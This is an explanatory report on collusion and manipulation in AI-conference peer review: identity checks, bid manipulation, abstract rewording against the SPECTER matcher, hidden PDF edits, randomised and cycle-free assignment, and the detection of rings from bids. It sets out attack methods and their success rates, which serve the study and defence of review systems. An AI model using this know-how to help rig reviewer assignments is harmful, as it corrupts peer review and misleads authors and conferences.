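OpenReview still relies mainly on email to check identity. Under its current instructions, *Signing up for OpenReview*, new users confirm an email address and give details of their career or education. Users with an address from an institution on OpenReview's list can activate their accounts immediately, while those with a public webmail address may wait up to two weeks for the support team to examine their profile. According to *Expediting Profile Activation*, an account with a genuine institutional address can also remain pending if OpenReview has not yet listed the institution.

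Independent researchers can join OpenReview, and the process is faster if they have a personal homepage that shows their name, affiliation and registered email address. OpenReview does not check passports at sign-up. It does prevent two accounts from listing the same homepage, which could expose an impostor who copies an existing user's profile but offers less protection to researchers who have never opened an account.

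The main conferences build on these profiles:

- NeurIPS required one from every author, reviewer and area chair in 2026. Its penalties for collusion include rejecting all of the offenders' papers, informing their employers and sharing their identities with related conferences.
- ICML required reviewers in 2026 to have been a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed papers, but left it to them to interpret "primary author". Volunteers had to supply an OpenReview profile.
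- ICLR requires one accepted paper at a listed venue for its 2027 conference, which it is reviewing this autumn. It uses OpenReview profiles to decide who qualifies, and can reject an author's submission if the profile contains incorrect information.
- CVPR, a large computer vision conference, asks for at least one confirmed email address of any kind and accepts "Independent Researcher" as a position.

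These rules make it easier to reject false information once somebody notices it, but they are less effective at registration. An impostor with an alias at a listed university can qualify for immediate activation, while an honest independent researcher may wait two weeks. OpenReview may also run checks that it does not advertise. Shah and colleagues wrote that it had already adopted several of their recommendations, but they did not say which.

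Journals are no further ahead than AI conferences. Lloyd wrote in April 2026 that relatively little had changed since STM began its work in 2023, and that most editorial platforms still accepted personal email addresses as proof of identity. He argues that even small obstacles could make fraud unprofitable for paper mills, businesses that produce fake research in bulk. That argument is weaker for AI conferences, because a researcher who wants one good review for one paper needs only one convincing account. The people behind the 94 profiles had also already gone to the trouble of getting university addresses.

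No published study has measured how much fraud any of these checks prevents. *Trust Through Verification* (2025), a presentation by the publishing software company ChronosHub, says that the effect of identity validation on research integrity "is still a hypothesis". A conference could test this by applying a stricter check to a random sample of existing reviewers and publishing how many failed it, how many turned out to be honest, and how many gave up reviewing.

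## How bids and paper text are used to steer reviewer assignment

A reviewer who has passed every identity check can still help an ally, but must first be assigned the ally's paper. Colluders can make that assignment more likely by raising the affinity score between the reviewer and the paper, either through bids or through the text that the software compares.

### The assignment problem

Write s(r,p) for the affinity score between reviewer r and paper p. Let x(r,p) be 1 if the reviewer gets the paper and 0 if not. The software chooses the values of x that

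maximise Σ s(r,p) · x(r,p), added up over all reviewers and papers,

within two limits:

- Each paper gets the number of reviews it needs: Σᵣ x(r,p) = R for every paper p.
- No reviewer gets too much work: Σₚ x(r,p) ≤ L for every reviewer r.

In their experiments for *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) assigned three reviewers to each paper and at most six papers to each reviewer. The software also sets x(r,p) to 0 whenever reviewer r has a declared conflict of interest with paper p.

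Conferences differ in how they combine text similarity with bids. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, used a formula based on the one from NeurIPS 2016:

s(r,p) = ½ · t(r,p) · 2^b(r,p)

Here t is the text similarity, a number from 0 to 1, and b is 1 if the reviewer bid positively on the paper and 0 otherwise. A positive bid therefore doubles the score. The ½ keeps scores between 0 and 1 but does not affect who gets a paper, so the following example leaves it out.

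Suppose an ally's paper needs one more reviewer. The colluder's text similarity to it is 0.3, and an honest expert's is 0.5. If neither bids, the expert scores higher. If only the colluder bids, the colluder's score doubles to 0.6 and the colluder gets the review. If both bid, the expert's score doubles to 1.0 and the expert gets the review. Under this formula, a colluder who bids can overtake an expert who doesn't if the colluder's text similarity is more than half the expert's.

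The manipulation therefore works best on papers that few honest reviewers bid on. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) reports that such papers are common. Even the reviewer with the highest score for a paper may not be assigned to it, though, because the software maximises the total score for the whole conference and may send that reviewer to another paper where they add more.

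At AAAI's 2021 conference, the reviewer had bid positively on the paper in 77.4% of assignments, and an estimated 79.3% of those assignments might not have happened without the bid, according to organisers' figures quoted in *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues, 2022). Multiplying the two percentages suggests that bids decided roughly 61% of all assignments.

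### Experiments with manipulated bids

Conferences keep bids confidential, so Wu and colleagues built an artificial conference from 2,446 published AI papers, with 2,483 researchers as reviewers. They generated honest bids from the researchers' citations and matched them to statistics from a real conference. They computed affinity scores with the formula NeurIPS used in 2014.

The team then picked 400 papers at random as targets. For each one, they ranked all reviewers by their honest affinity score and had a dishonest reviewer place the highest possible bid on the target and no other bids. Reviewers ranked 16th to 31st had no chance of getting the paper when they bid honestly, but got it more than 70% of the time with the dishonest bid. Even reviewers ranked 2,048th or lower, who knew little about the topic, succeeded about 40% of the time. An author can therefore find an accomplice in almost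 the entire reviewer pool. A reviewer could use the same method to get a rival's paper and reject it.

A reviewer who bids on only one paper is easy to notice, and AAAI has required a minimum number of positive bids partly to prevent this. Wu and colleagues also tested a stronger attack on their own scoring system, which learned reviewers' interests from everybody's bids and was much harder to manipulate than the 2014 formula. They assumed the attackers knew exactly how the system worked and could see all other bids. A reviewer who started in 51st place for the target paper was assigned it up to 5% of the time when acting alone and 22% of the time in a group of ten.

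Wu and colleagues' dishonest reviewers followed a fixed rule. To see how people would manipulate their bids, Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues ran a mock conference in a graduate AI course at Carnegie Mellon University. They invented 28 paper titles and gave each student a reviewer profile and one paper to treat as their own. The students first bid honestly. They then bid again, most of them in groups of two to four, with instructions to try to get assigned one another's papers. The organisers warned them that the programme chairs would look for suspicious bids. Thirty-five students completed the honest round and 31 completed the dishonest one.

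The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the student was assigned at least one target paper. They placed each group among randomly chosen honest bidders and repeated the assignment 100 times. The two most popular strategies, which 20 of the 31 students used, relied mainly on positive bids on allies' papers and succeeded every time. A more elaborate strategy, in which group members also coordinated their bids on other papers, rarely worked, probably because the few students who tried it carried it out badly.

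Success was easier at the mock conference than it would be at a real one. Each student had three target papers among the 27 they had not written, so a random assignment of three papers would include at least one target about 31% of the time. The researchers had also grouped students with similar interests. To address the small size, they simulated a conference with 5,000 reviewers and 5,000 papers, where all four strategies they could model were very successful. In both cases the scoring formula helped the colluders, because a positive bid from a reviewer in an unrelated area counted as much as no bid from a perfectly matched one.

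Colluders who want to avoid detection have to bid less aggressively, which lowers their success. In the 2024 study, Jecmen and colleagues added artificial collusion rings to two sets of bids, one from a real 2021 conference and one from Wu and colleagues' artificial conference. Colluders who escaped every detection method tested were still assigned up to 30% of their allies' papers in the real data and 24% in the artificial data.

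Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the effects of dishonest bids on review scores in *CABAL*. They had language models play the reviewers, which let them rerun the same conference with and without collusion. The conference had 140 reviewers, modelled on real researchers, and 100 invented papers. Each collusion ring had two or three members with overlapping expertise.

When everyone bid honestly, ring members were assigned about 18–23% of the allies' papers they would have targeted, because they worked on similar topics. Dishonest bids raised this share to 62–64%. Colluders then scored those papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than the papers' honest reviewers did, which raised the papers' average scores by almost 0.9 points.

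Zhou and colleagues' assignment rule gave bids an unusually large weight. Raising a bid by one level added more to the score than any possible difference in text similarity between two well-matched reviewers. A conference that gives bids less weight would probably see a smaller effect.

A larger reviewer pool makes colluders less likely to receive one another's papers by chance, but it offers much less protection if they can bid for those papers. Li and colleagues simulated a ring of 20 among 10,000 reviewers. When the conference assigned papers at random, collusion won acceptance for only 0.243% of the ring's papers, because members rarely received one another's work. That share rose to 71.0% when the conference granted 30% of the members' bids on allies' papers.

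### Bidding partners who have never met

These experiments assume that a group already exists. Xing and Brian report that reviewers now look for partners in public posts on social platforms, asking strangers to exchange bids and favourable reviews at a named conference. They reproduce three such discussions, translated and lightly paraphrased, but withhold the names of the platform, the people and the conferences. This protects privacy but makes the posts hard for others to check. The posts are evidence that people seek these deals, but they do not show how often the partners get to review each other's papers.

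A stranger also has little reason to keep a promise to write an inflated review. The review takes effort and risks punishment, and writing it does not change the partner's review of the stranger's own paper. Xing and Brian's mathematical model therefore predicts that a one-off deal will fail. Repeated deals can last because authors see the reviews of their own papers, new deadlines arrive every few months, and the recruitment group remembers who broke a promise.

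In the model, two colluders can keep cooperating if

δ ≥ (dπ + e)/b + c/(ρb)

The left side, δ, is how much a colluder values the next conference relative to this one, from 0 to 1. On the right, b is the value of a favourable review, d is the chance of being caught, π is the size of the penalty, e is the effort of writing a convincing inflated review, c is the loss from using up a bid, and ρ is the chance that a bid leads to the desired assignment. A higher ρ makes the right side smaller, so more reliable manipulation also makes it easier for strangers to keep a deal going.

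Xing and Brian's simulation gives a rough estimate of ρ. Pairs who simply bid on each other's papers were assigned them 31% of the time. Rings that also disguised their bids and manipulated text similarity succeeded 67% of the time. Collusion modestly raised the chance of acceptance for a paper by a member of a simple pair, from 25.0% to 28.2%. The other quantities in the formula are hard to measure, and Xing and Brian tried a range of values for them.

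### Reviewer profiles and reworded abstracts

Concern about dishonest bids led some organisers to rely more on text matching. CVPR and ACL Rolling Review stopped using bids. Wu and colleagues also assumed that colluders could not change text similarity. In *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024) tested that assumption on SPECTER, a publicly available model that many AI conferences use.

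SPECTER turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Its developers trained it so that papers that cite each other have similar embeddings. The similarity between a submission p and a reviewer's past paper q is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

similarity(p,q) = (v_p · v_q) / (|v_p| |v_q|)

The conference then takes either the average or the maximum of the similarities across the reviewer's past papers. Suppose a reviewer has four papers, with similarities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 to a submission. The maximum is 0.9 and the average is 0.65. If the reviewer's profile lists only the first paper, the average rises to 0.9. Many conferences let reviewers choose which papers appear in their profiles, since an honest researcher may have moved to a new topic.

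Hsieh and colleagues assumed that an author and a reviewer were colluding. The reviewer could choose which past papers to list, and the author could reword the abstract, with help from a language model, to bring it closer to the reviewer's work. The new abstract could not contain false statements and had to fit the paper. The colluders could use the public SPECTER model and the previous year's list of reviewers, but could not see the current list.

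The researchers tested this on 3,218 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023 and 7,900 of the conference's reviewers. They selected pairs in which the reviewer ranked 20th, 101st, 501st or 1,001st in similarity to the paper before any manipulation. OpenReview sets the similarity to zero for reviewers below 100th place, so a reviewer in 101st place would be very unlikely to be assigned the paper without manipulation. The table shows the results when a language model reworded the abstracts without human supervision.

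| Reviewer's honest rank | Ranked first after manipulation | In the top five after manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 98% |
| 101 | 74% | 93% |
| 501 | 60% | 83% |
| 1,001 | 48% | 67% |

Rewording supervised by a person worked about as well as fully automatic rewording. In 25 supervised attempts, 92% of the reviewers who started in 101st place reached the top five. Changing only the reviewer's profile was enough in 41% of cases.

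Rewording the abstract alone moved reviewers from 101st place into the top five in 49% of cases when the conference used the maximum similarity and 32% when it used the average. *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, a short summary by Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, reports that combining both methods succeeded in only 19% of cases when reviewers had to list ten past papers. Requiring ten papers would be awkward for researchers who have changed fields and for newcomers who have written fewer.

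Keeping the current list of reviewers secret would offer little protection. Colluders' ranks among the 2022 reviewers predicted their ranks among the 2023 reviewers, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.93, so colluders could estimate their chances from an earlier list before submitting.

The researchers also checked whether honest reviewers would notice the rewording. They recruited 58 people with reviewing experience, who wrote 116 short assessments of papers without knowing the purpose of the study. Some papers had manipulated abstracts, and the rest had abstracts that a language model had paraphrased harmlessly. Participants found the abstract inconsistent with the paper in 24% of assessments of manipulated papers and 6% of the others, but nobody suspected deliberate manipulation. The manipulated abstracts came straight from a language model, so colluders who checked the wording would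 probably attract fewer complaints.

The percentages in the table measure how often a reviewer reached the top of the similarity list, which is easier than being assigned the paper. Hsieh and colleagues left out workload limits, conflicts of interest and other reviewers' bids, any of which could keep a top-ranked reviewer from being assigned the paper. However, at a conference with bidding, a colluder could combine a positive bid with the improved text similarity.

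### Manipulating a submission without an accomplice

An author may also want to influence who reviews a paper without involving the reviewer, perhaps to avoid a strict expert or get someone who might miss a weakness. In *No more Reviewer #2*, Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023) showed that an author could do this by changing only the submission. They attacked Autobid, an open-source program modeled on the Toronto Paper Matching System, which many conferences used at the time. Autobid represents each paper as a mixture of topics, based on how often different words appear in it.

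The researchers simulated a computer security conference with its real committee of 165 reviewers and used 32 of its accepted papers as submissions. Each paper went to the five reviewers with the highest scores for it. The attackers usually tried to bring in a reviewer ranked sixth to tenth or push out one of the top five. These changes in rank were much smaller than those in Hsieh and colleagues' experiments.

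With full access to the matching system, including its data on reviewers, the attackers succeeded in 99.7% of cases. They then repeated the test without that access, using substitute models built from public information about the committee. They could still bring in a chosen reviewer up to 90% of the time and remove one up to 81% of the time.

Those high success rates depended on changes to the PDF file that the software read but a human reader could not see. Such changes are hard to explain if someone finds them. When attackers made only visible changes to the text, such as different wording and extra references, about 41% of attempts succeeded, even with full access to the system. Allowing four times as many changes raised this to 67%. The researchers tested only cases that required no more than 1,000 word changes, so harder cases would probably have lower success rates.

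Visible changes were hard to recognise as manipulation. Eisenhofer and colleagues asked 21 security researchers to assess one paper each and then say whether someone had manipulated it. The participants flagged one of the 12 manipulated papers and two of the nine genuine ones. The test was small, and a third of the participants had never written a review.

Hidden changes are easier to stop than visible ones. Eisenhofer and colleagues replaced the program's usual text extraction with software that reads the visible page as an image. This made the hidden changes ineffective, but the visible ones worked as well as before. Reading a paper this way took 56 seconds instead of 0.14. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reported that the team had told the operators of reviewing systems about the attack and possible countermeasures.

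The main simulations left out workload limits and conflicts of interest. In a separate test with workload limits and up to 1,000 competing submissions, the attack remained effective but became slightly less reliable as the number of submissions grew.

### Assignment systems in 2026

Some of the largest conferences still use bids. AAAI used them for its 2027 conference, where it received the reports of coordinated bidding. The experiments on bids apply directly to such conferences, but their exact success rates do not. Wu and colleagues used a formula from 2014, and the two studies by Jecmen and colleagues used versions of one from 2016. Conferences have since changed how much weight they give bids and added restrictions on who can review what.

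Attacks on text matching matter more at conferences without bidding, because text similarity largely determines the assignment there. SPECTER was a default option on OpenReview when Hsieh and colleagues tested it, and they listed NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR among its users. In September 2026, Xing and Brian still described document embeddings such as SPECTER as the method current systems use. Hsieh and colleagues also found similar weaknesses in a second version of SPECTER in preliminary tests.

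The platform that Hsieh and colleagues alerted has since introduced safeguards for conference organisers, and at least one major AI conference has used them. The researchers did not publish a test of the attack against these safeguards, so the results in the table show what colluders could do before the changes. The current risk depends partly on which safeguards each conference turns on.

The hidden PDF changes that Eisenhofer and colleagues tested would not affect a system that compares only titles and abstracts, especially if authors enter these separately on a website. Changes to the visible wording remain a risk. Eisenhofer and colleagues found that topic models were more resistant to small changes than neural networks, the kind of model SPECTER uses. Colluders also now have better writing tools than the January 2024 version of GPT-4 that Hsieh and colleagues used in their experiments.

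## Assignment rules that limit collusion

A conference can limit collusion by changing how its software turns affinity scores into an assignment, rather than trying to keep every bid and profile honest. A new restriction may stop the software from choosing the assignment with the highest total affinity, so researchers usually report the percentage of total affinity lost under each rule. This measure is imperfect because affinity only predicts how well a reviewer suits a paper, and dishonest bids may already have inflated the total.

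### Randomised assignment

Under the standard method, a colluder whose affinity score is high enough is certain to get the paper. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed making that outcome uncertain. In their version, x(r,p) is no longer just 0 or 1 but the probability that reviewer r gets paper p, and the organisers choose a maximum probability q. The software then solves a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard programs handle quickly. It maximises the expected total affinity within the usual limits on reviews and workload, plus one new limit for every reviewer and paper:

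0 ≤ x(r,p) ≤ q

Suppose a paper needs one reviewer. A colluder has an affinity score of 1.0 for it and an honest expert has 0.8. The standard method always picks the colluder. With the cap q set to 0.5, each gets the paper half the time, and the expected affinity falls by 10%, to 0.9. Dishonest bids and reworded abstracts can raise the colluder's score, but the colluder still gets the paper at most half the time. The same limit applies to a reviewer who wants to get a rival's paper rejected.

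The software turns these probabilities into an assignment by shifting probability around closed loops of reviewers and papers. Deciding each pairing independently would give some papers too many reviews and others too few. Suppose two reviewers each have a 50% chance of being assigned paper A and a 50% chance of being assigned paper B. The software can raise reviewer 1's probability for paper A, lower it for paper B by the same amount, and do the opposite for reviewer 2. Each paper's expected number of reviews and each reviewer's expected workload stay the same.

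The software can also go round the loop in the other direction, and it picks the direction at random. If it can shift the probabilities by α one way and by β the other before one of them reaches 0 or 1, it chooses the first direction with probability β/(α + β). The expected change is then zero:

α · β/(α + β) − β · α/(α + β) = 0

The procedure repeats this step until every probability is 0 or 1. Each reviewer is therefore assigned to each paper with exactly the probability set by the linear programme.

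Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. Capping the probability of each reviewer-paper assignment at 0.5 kept 90.8% of the highest possible total affinity. They also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid for one paper and against all the others. Under the standard method, the reviewer with the eighth-highest text similarity to the paper never got it without bidding but always got it with the dishonest bids. With the cap, those bids succeeded half the time. The cap occasionally gave dishonest reviewers from unrelated fields a slightly better chance, because it spread each paper's assignment probability over more reviewers.

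A lower cap gives more protection but reduces affinity, and a small conference can have too few reviewers for a low cap. With 24 reviewers and a cap of 10%, a paper would get at most 2.4 reviews on average, which is too few if it needs three.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a single cap also leaves some protection unused. For example, if a research area has three papers that each need one review, and three equally suitable reviewers, giving each reviewer a one-in-three chance of each paper would not lower the quality of the assignment. With q = 0.5, however, the linear programme scores a solution just as highly if only two reviewers could get each paper, with a 50% chance each, and existing software tends to return that kind of solution.

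Xu and colleagues' alternative, called Perturbed Maximization, replaces x, the probability of assigning a reviewer to a paper, with a function that rises more slowly as x grows, such as x − βx², where β is between 0 and 1. If three reviewers each have an affinity of 1 for a paper, splitting the probability evenly among all three scores 1 − β/3 and splitting it evenly between two scores 1 − β/2, so the software selects the three-way split. In tests on data from two conferences, the method spread assignments more widely with a small loss of affinity.

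Capping each reviewer separately does not stop two accomplices from being assigned to the same paper, where they could outvote a single honest reviewer. Jecmen and colleagues' 2020 method can also prevent two people from the same group, such as a university, from reviewing the same paper. With random groups of 15, this did not reduce affinity any further than the cap already had. Real groups would probably reduce it more, because colleagues often share a specialty. Organisers cannot efficiently extend the method to an arbitrary list of suspicious pairs, because that problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

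### Cycle-free assignment

A second approach removes the opportunity for authors to trade reviews directly. In a review cycle of length z, each of z authors reviews a paper by the next, and the last reviews a paper by the first. The shortest cycle involving more than one person is the 2-cycle that AAAI worried about in 2026, in which two authors review each other's papers.

Standard optimisation does not avoid such cycles, and good matches are often mutual, since two authors who work on the same narrow topic may each be among the best reviewers for the other's paper. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein, 2021) measured how often this happens in samples from the ICLR 2018 data. With 900 papers and 450 reviewers, all of them authors, the standard method placed 32% of reviewers and 15% of papers in 2-cycles, where two authors review each other's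 work. Including cycles of three and four raised the shares to 55% and 27%. The data contained no bids, so these cycles came from ordinary text matching rather than collusion.

In samples of 200 papers, adding more author-reviewers reduced the share of reviewers in cycles but increased the share of papers in them, probably because more papers then had an author among the reviewers.

Boehmer and colleagues proved that finding a cycle-free assignment is NP-hard. The problem remains NP-hard when the conference bans only 2-cycles and each reviewer is qualified for at most three papers. It is also NP-hard when everyone is qualified to review every paper, if papers can have many authors and authors can have many papers.

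These are worst cases, and large conferences usually have more room to manoeuvre. Boehmer and colleagues also proved that a solution always exists under certain conditions. Suppose a conference has at least as many reviewers as papers, each paper needs three reviews, and each reviewer takes at most six papers. In a simplified case, a solution without cycles up to length z exists if

n − 6 ≥ 1.5c + Δ^z · (2 · 6^z + 3^z)

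Here n is the number of papers, c is the largest number of papers with which any reviewer has a conflict of interest, and Δ is the maximum number of authors per paper and of papers per author. AAAI 2022 received 9,251 submissions and allowed up to ten papers per author. If no paper had more than ten authors and no reviewer had more than 700 conflicts, the left side is 9,245 and the right side is 9,150 for 2-cycles, so the guarantee just holds. For cycles of length up to three, the right side is about 460,000. A solution may still exist in that case, but this proof doesn't guarantee one.

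In practice, a simple heuristic did much better than the proof guarantees. It repeatedly assigns the reviewer-paper pair with the highest affinity among those that would not complete a short cycle. If it gets stuck, it moves a reviewer from one paper to another to make room. It found a valid assignment in every experiment. Banning 2-cycles this way reduced total affinity by about 3.1%, and banning cycles of length up to four reduced it by 3.3%. With an exact method, banning 2-cycles reduced total affinity by at most 0.8% on average, but the method ran out of memory on 3-cycles when there were more than 225 papers.

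### Co-authors, regions and mutual bids at AAAI

AAAI combined several restrictions at its 2021 conference, as its organisers explained in *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, 2022). Most were soft constraints, meaning that the software could break them, with a penalty to the assignment's score. On an affinity scale from 0 to 1, the penalty was 0.3 points for assigning two past co-authors to review the same paper and 0.2 for assigning two people who shared a co-author. Each additional world region among a paper's reviewers added 0.1 points. The penalty was only 0.05 when two reviewers who had bid on each other's papers were assigned to review them, so the software still allowed such an exchange if avoiding it would have reduced affinity by more than that.

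The organisers reran the assignment with and without these rules, as if the whole conference had taken place in one round of reviewing.

| What the rule discourages | Reduction in violations | Affinity lost |
|---|---|---|
| Past co-authors reviewing the same paper | 88% | 1.17% |
| Reviewers from one region on the same paper | 24% | 0.85% |
| Mutual bidders reviewing each other | 85% | 0.01% |

These restrictions, together with a rule that spread experienced reviewers across papers, caused a 2.04% loss. The loss was small partly because the software considered 1,446 reviewers qualified for the median paper. A small conference, or a narrow specialty within a large one, would have fewer substitutes.

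The rule on mutual bids left 42 violations among 26,916 assignments, compared with roughly 270 without it. But AAAI's method from the year before, which had no such rule, produced only 22 on the same data. Leyton-Brown and colleagues attribute the lower number to the smaller weight the earlier method gave to positive bids. Reducing the influence of bids can therefore prevent more exchanges than a mild penalty does. The 2021 penalty also applied only if both halves of the exchange went through, and the organisers later recommended penalising each half separately.

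AAAI also searched publication records for conflicts of interest that people had not declared. It barred reviewers from judging papers by anyone they had published with in the previous five years, or had written more than six papers with at any time. It inferred who had supervised whom from patterns of co-authorship. These checks added at least one conflict to 78.8% of submissions. They make it harder to hide conflicts, which members of Littman's ring did, but they cannot detect ties between people who met in an online group and have never published together.

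### Limiting or abolishing bids

In 2021 AAAI ignored all bids from ordinary reviewers who had placed fewer than nine positive bids. It also discarded all of a reviewer's bids if at least 40% of their positive bids went to papers by one author. If two reviewers bid on each other's papers, and those bids made up at least 60% of their combined positive bids, it discarded all bids from both. Leyton-Brown and colleagues accepted that these rules would catch some innocent people in small fields. They inspected bids by hand and found that the rules had already removed every bid they considered problematic, although they had no independent record of who was colluding.

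Colluders who know the minimum number of bids can meet it without weakening their attack by placing the extra bids on papers so far from their expertise that they are unlikely to be assigned them (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2022, *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment*). A minimum still has some value because it encourages honest reviewers to bid more, which leaves fewer papers with very few bids.

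Another option is to show each reviewer only a random selection of papers. If reviewers see half the papers and can receive only those, a colluder has at most a 50% chance of getting the target paper. But a 50% cap on assignment probabilities gives the same guarantee with at least as much expected affinity. Averaging the assignments over all possible selections gives probabilities of at most 50%, which the cap also allows, so the linear programme's solution must have at least as much expected affinity. The cap's drawback is that reviewers may spend time bidding on papers that the random draw then gives to someone else.

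Wu and colleagues' manipulation-resistant system keeps bids but gives even honest ones little influence. When Jecmen and colleagues tested it for their 2022 paper, most of the 1,000 reviewers received the same papers whether they bid or not. Bidding changed the assignment much more under a standard formula. Reviewers who notice that their bids rarely matter may stop bidding, which would leave the system with fewer bids to learn from.

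Abolishing bids removes this kind of manipulation, but honest reviewers lose their only direct way to correct a bad text match. A reviewer new to a field may have no papers there for the software to compare. Jecmen and colleagues also cite a study in which reviewers felt more confident about papers they had bid on, though this doesn't show that their reviews were better. Colluders could still use the attack on text matching that Hsieh and colleagues demonstrated.

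### Pairs, longer rings and deals across conferences

The rules differ most in how they handle colluders who reorganise. Three authors can avoid a ban on 2-cycles by reviewing in a circle, and in general a ring needs only one more member than the longest banned cycle. Two authors can also review each other's papers at different conferences, such as ICML and NeurIPS, so that neither conference's assignment contains a cycle.

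| Rule | Pair at one conference | Longer ring | Exchange over two conferences | Affinity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% cap | Each wanted review happens at most half the time | Same limit per member, but several can target one paper | Same limit at each conference | 9.2% |
| No 2-cycles | Blocks mutual reviews | No effect on a circle of three or more | No effect | Up to 0.8% |
| No cycles up to length four | Blocks mutual reviews | Blocks circles of three or four | No effect | 3.3% |
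| Separating co-authors and regions | Little effect, since each paper has one accomplice | Keeps some accomplices off the same paper | Little effect on a pair | 1.17% and 0.85% |
| No bids | Leaves text manipulation | Leaves text manipulation | Leaves text manipulation | No comparable figure |

The reductions in affinity were measured with different data and formulas, so small differences between them mean little. Banning 2-cycles, for example, reduced affinity by 0.8% in tests where reviewers were scarce and every reviewer was an author. AAAI's soft version reduced it by only 0.01% because it applied only to mutual bidders and many substitute reviewers were available.

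Only the cap guarantees a limit on all three kinds of exchange, but a 50% cap limits groups less than it limits individuals. If two ring members target an ally's paper and each has a 50% chance of getting it, at least one will succeed 75% of the time if the draws are independent. If the draws are not independent, the cap alone would allow one or the other to succeed every time. Adding a ban on short cycles would close off the easiest exchanges, and separating close associates would make it harder to place two accomplices on one paper.

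Random assignment may also undermine trust between colluders. Xing and Brian point out that colluders can't see each other's bids, so they can't tell whether someone who didn't get a partner's paper bid and lost or never bid. A cap makes losing bids common, which gives members who never bid a good excuse and makes them harder to punish. It also lowers ρ, the chance that a bid leads to the wanted assignment, in the condition for lasting cooperation. For the rings that succeeded 67% of the time in Xing and Brian's simulation, a 50% cap would raise the term c/(ρb) by at least a third. This argument applies mainly to strangers, since old friends may trust each other without checking.

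### Rules in use in 2025 and 2026

AAAI has the longest public record of using these rules. In 2022 it limited bids, capped assignment probabilities and required at least one reviewer from outside the authors' region. According to Xu and colleagues, by 2023 AAAI had used the cap at several conferences and OpenReview had built it into its software. ICML and IJCAI, another large AI conference, adopted all or part of AAAI's 2021 system in 2022. AAAI used a soft penalty for mutual assignments in 2021 and has a stricter, hard constraint on some of them for 2027.

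The other large conferences differ on whether to use bids. NeurIPS told its 2025 reviewers that their bids were an important input to the assignment. It also warned that a small number of reviewers had bid deceptively in past years, and that it would request an ethics investigation of anyone it suspected. ICML still asked its reviewers to bid in 2026, while CVPR and ACL Rolling Review do not use bids. On the NeurIPS blog, Xu, Fang and colleagues also supported randomisation, presenting Perturbed Maximization as a way to break collusion rings. The cap is available to any conference on OpenReview, but this does not show how many have turned it on or what value of q they chose.

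Randomised assignment makes it easier to measure how much these rules reduce the quality of actual reviews. It sometimes gives a paper to a reviewer the standard method would not have chosen, so researchers can compare the resulting reviews. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses this randomness to estimate how a different assignment policy would have affected review quality, without the many extra reviews that a controlled experiment requires.

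Measuring how much collusion the rules prevent is hard. Jecmen and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could measure exactly how much their method reduced manipulation at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers were manipulating their assignments.

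## Detecting colluding and self-serving reviewers

Rules that limit collusion also restrict honest reviewers, and they don't identify the colluders. If a conference could identify them, it could keep them away from one another's papers without changing anyone else's assignments. Investigations often start with the bids, so in 2024 Jecmen and colleagues tested whether software could find collusion rings from bids and authorship alone.

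### Searching bids for tight groups

The researchers drew the bids as a network, with an arrow from reviewer A to reviewer B whenever A had bid on at least one of B's papers. A group of k reviewers has k(k − 1) possible arrows, and its density is the share of them that exist:

density = arrows inside the group / k(k − 1)

If ten colluders all bid on one another's papers, the group has all 90 possible arrows and a density of 100%. A more cautious ring might leave out 18 of them, which lowers the density to 80%.

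One of the two datasets contained real bids from AAMAS 2021, a conference on autonomous agents, with 596 reviewers and 526 papers. AAMAS did not publish who wrote each paper, so Jecmen and colleagues treated three people with a declared conflict of interest as its authors. The other dataset was the artificial conference that Wu and colleagues had built. Jecmen and colleagues assumed that all the original bids were honest, then planted rings of 2 to 34 members by choosing authors at random and adding bids until the group reached a set density.

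Honest reviewers formed many tight groups. In the AAMAS data, 1,113 pairs had bid on each other's papers, and in 13 groups of six, every member had bid on papers by every other member. At least 300,000 groups of ten had a density of 80% or more, although many of these shared members. A colluding ring of ten at that density would therefore look like many honest groups.

Larger or denser rings stand out more, but the software still has to pick them out without knowing their size. The researchers tried several methods, including some that had caught fraud elsewhere:

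- Densest-subgraph search looks for the group with the most arrows per member. It performed badly because it usually returned far too many people.
- Quasi-clique search counts the arrows in a group and subtracts a third of the possible number, which penalises large, loosely connected groups.
- TellTail compares a group's links with the number expected if all links were shuffled at random. It had previously detected fake followers on Twitter.
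- Fraudar, which its developers designed to find fake product reviews, works on a network of reviewers and papers. It gives less weight to bids on popular papers, so colluders gain little by adding such bids as camouflage.

The researchers scored each method by its overlap with the planted ring, which is the number of people in both the ring and the flagged group divided by the number in either. TellTail did best on the AAMAS reviewer network. The table shows its average overlap over 50 attempts.

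| Density of the ring | 12 members | 14 members | 20 members | 28 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 2% | 2% | 30% | 100% |
| 70% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 79% |
| 60% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% |

TellTail missed a ring almost completely but found nearly all of it once a few more members joined. Colluders could avoid detection by keeping the ring small or skipping some bids. The other methods had different weaknesses, and none made up for TellTail's. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best overlap any method achieved on either dataset was 31%.

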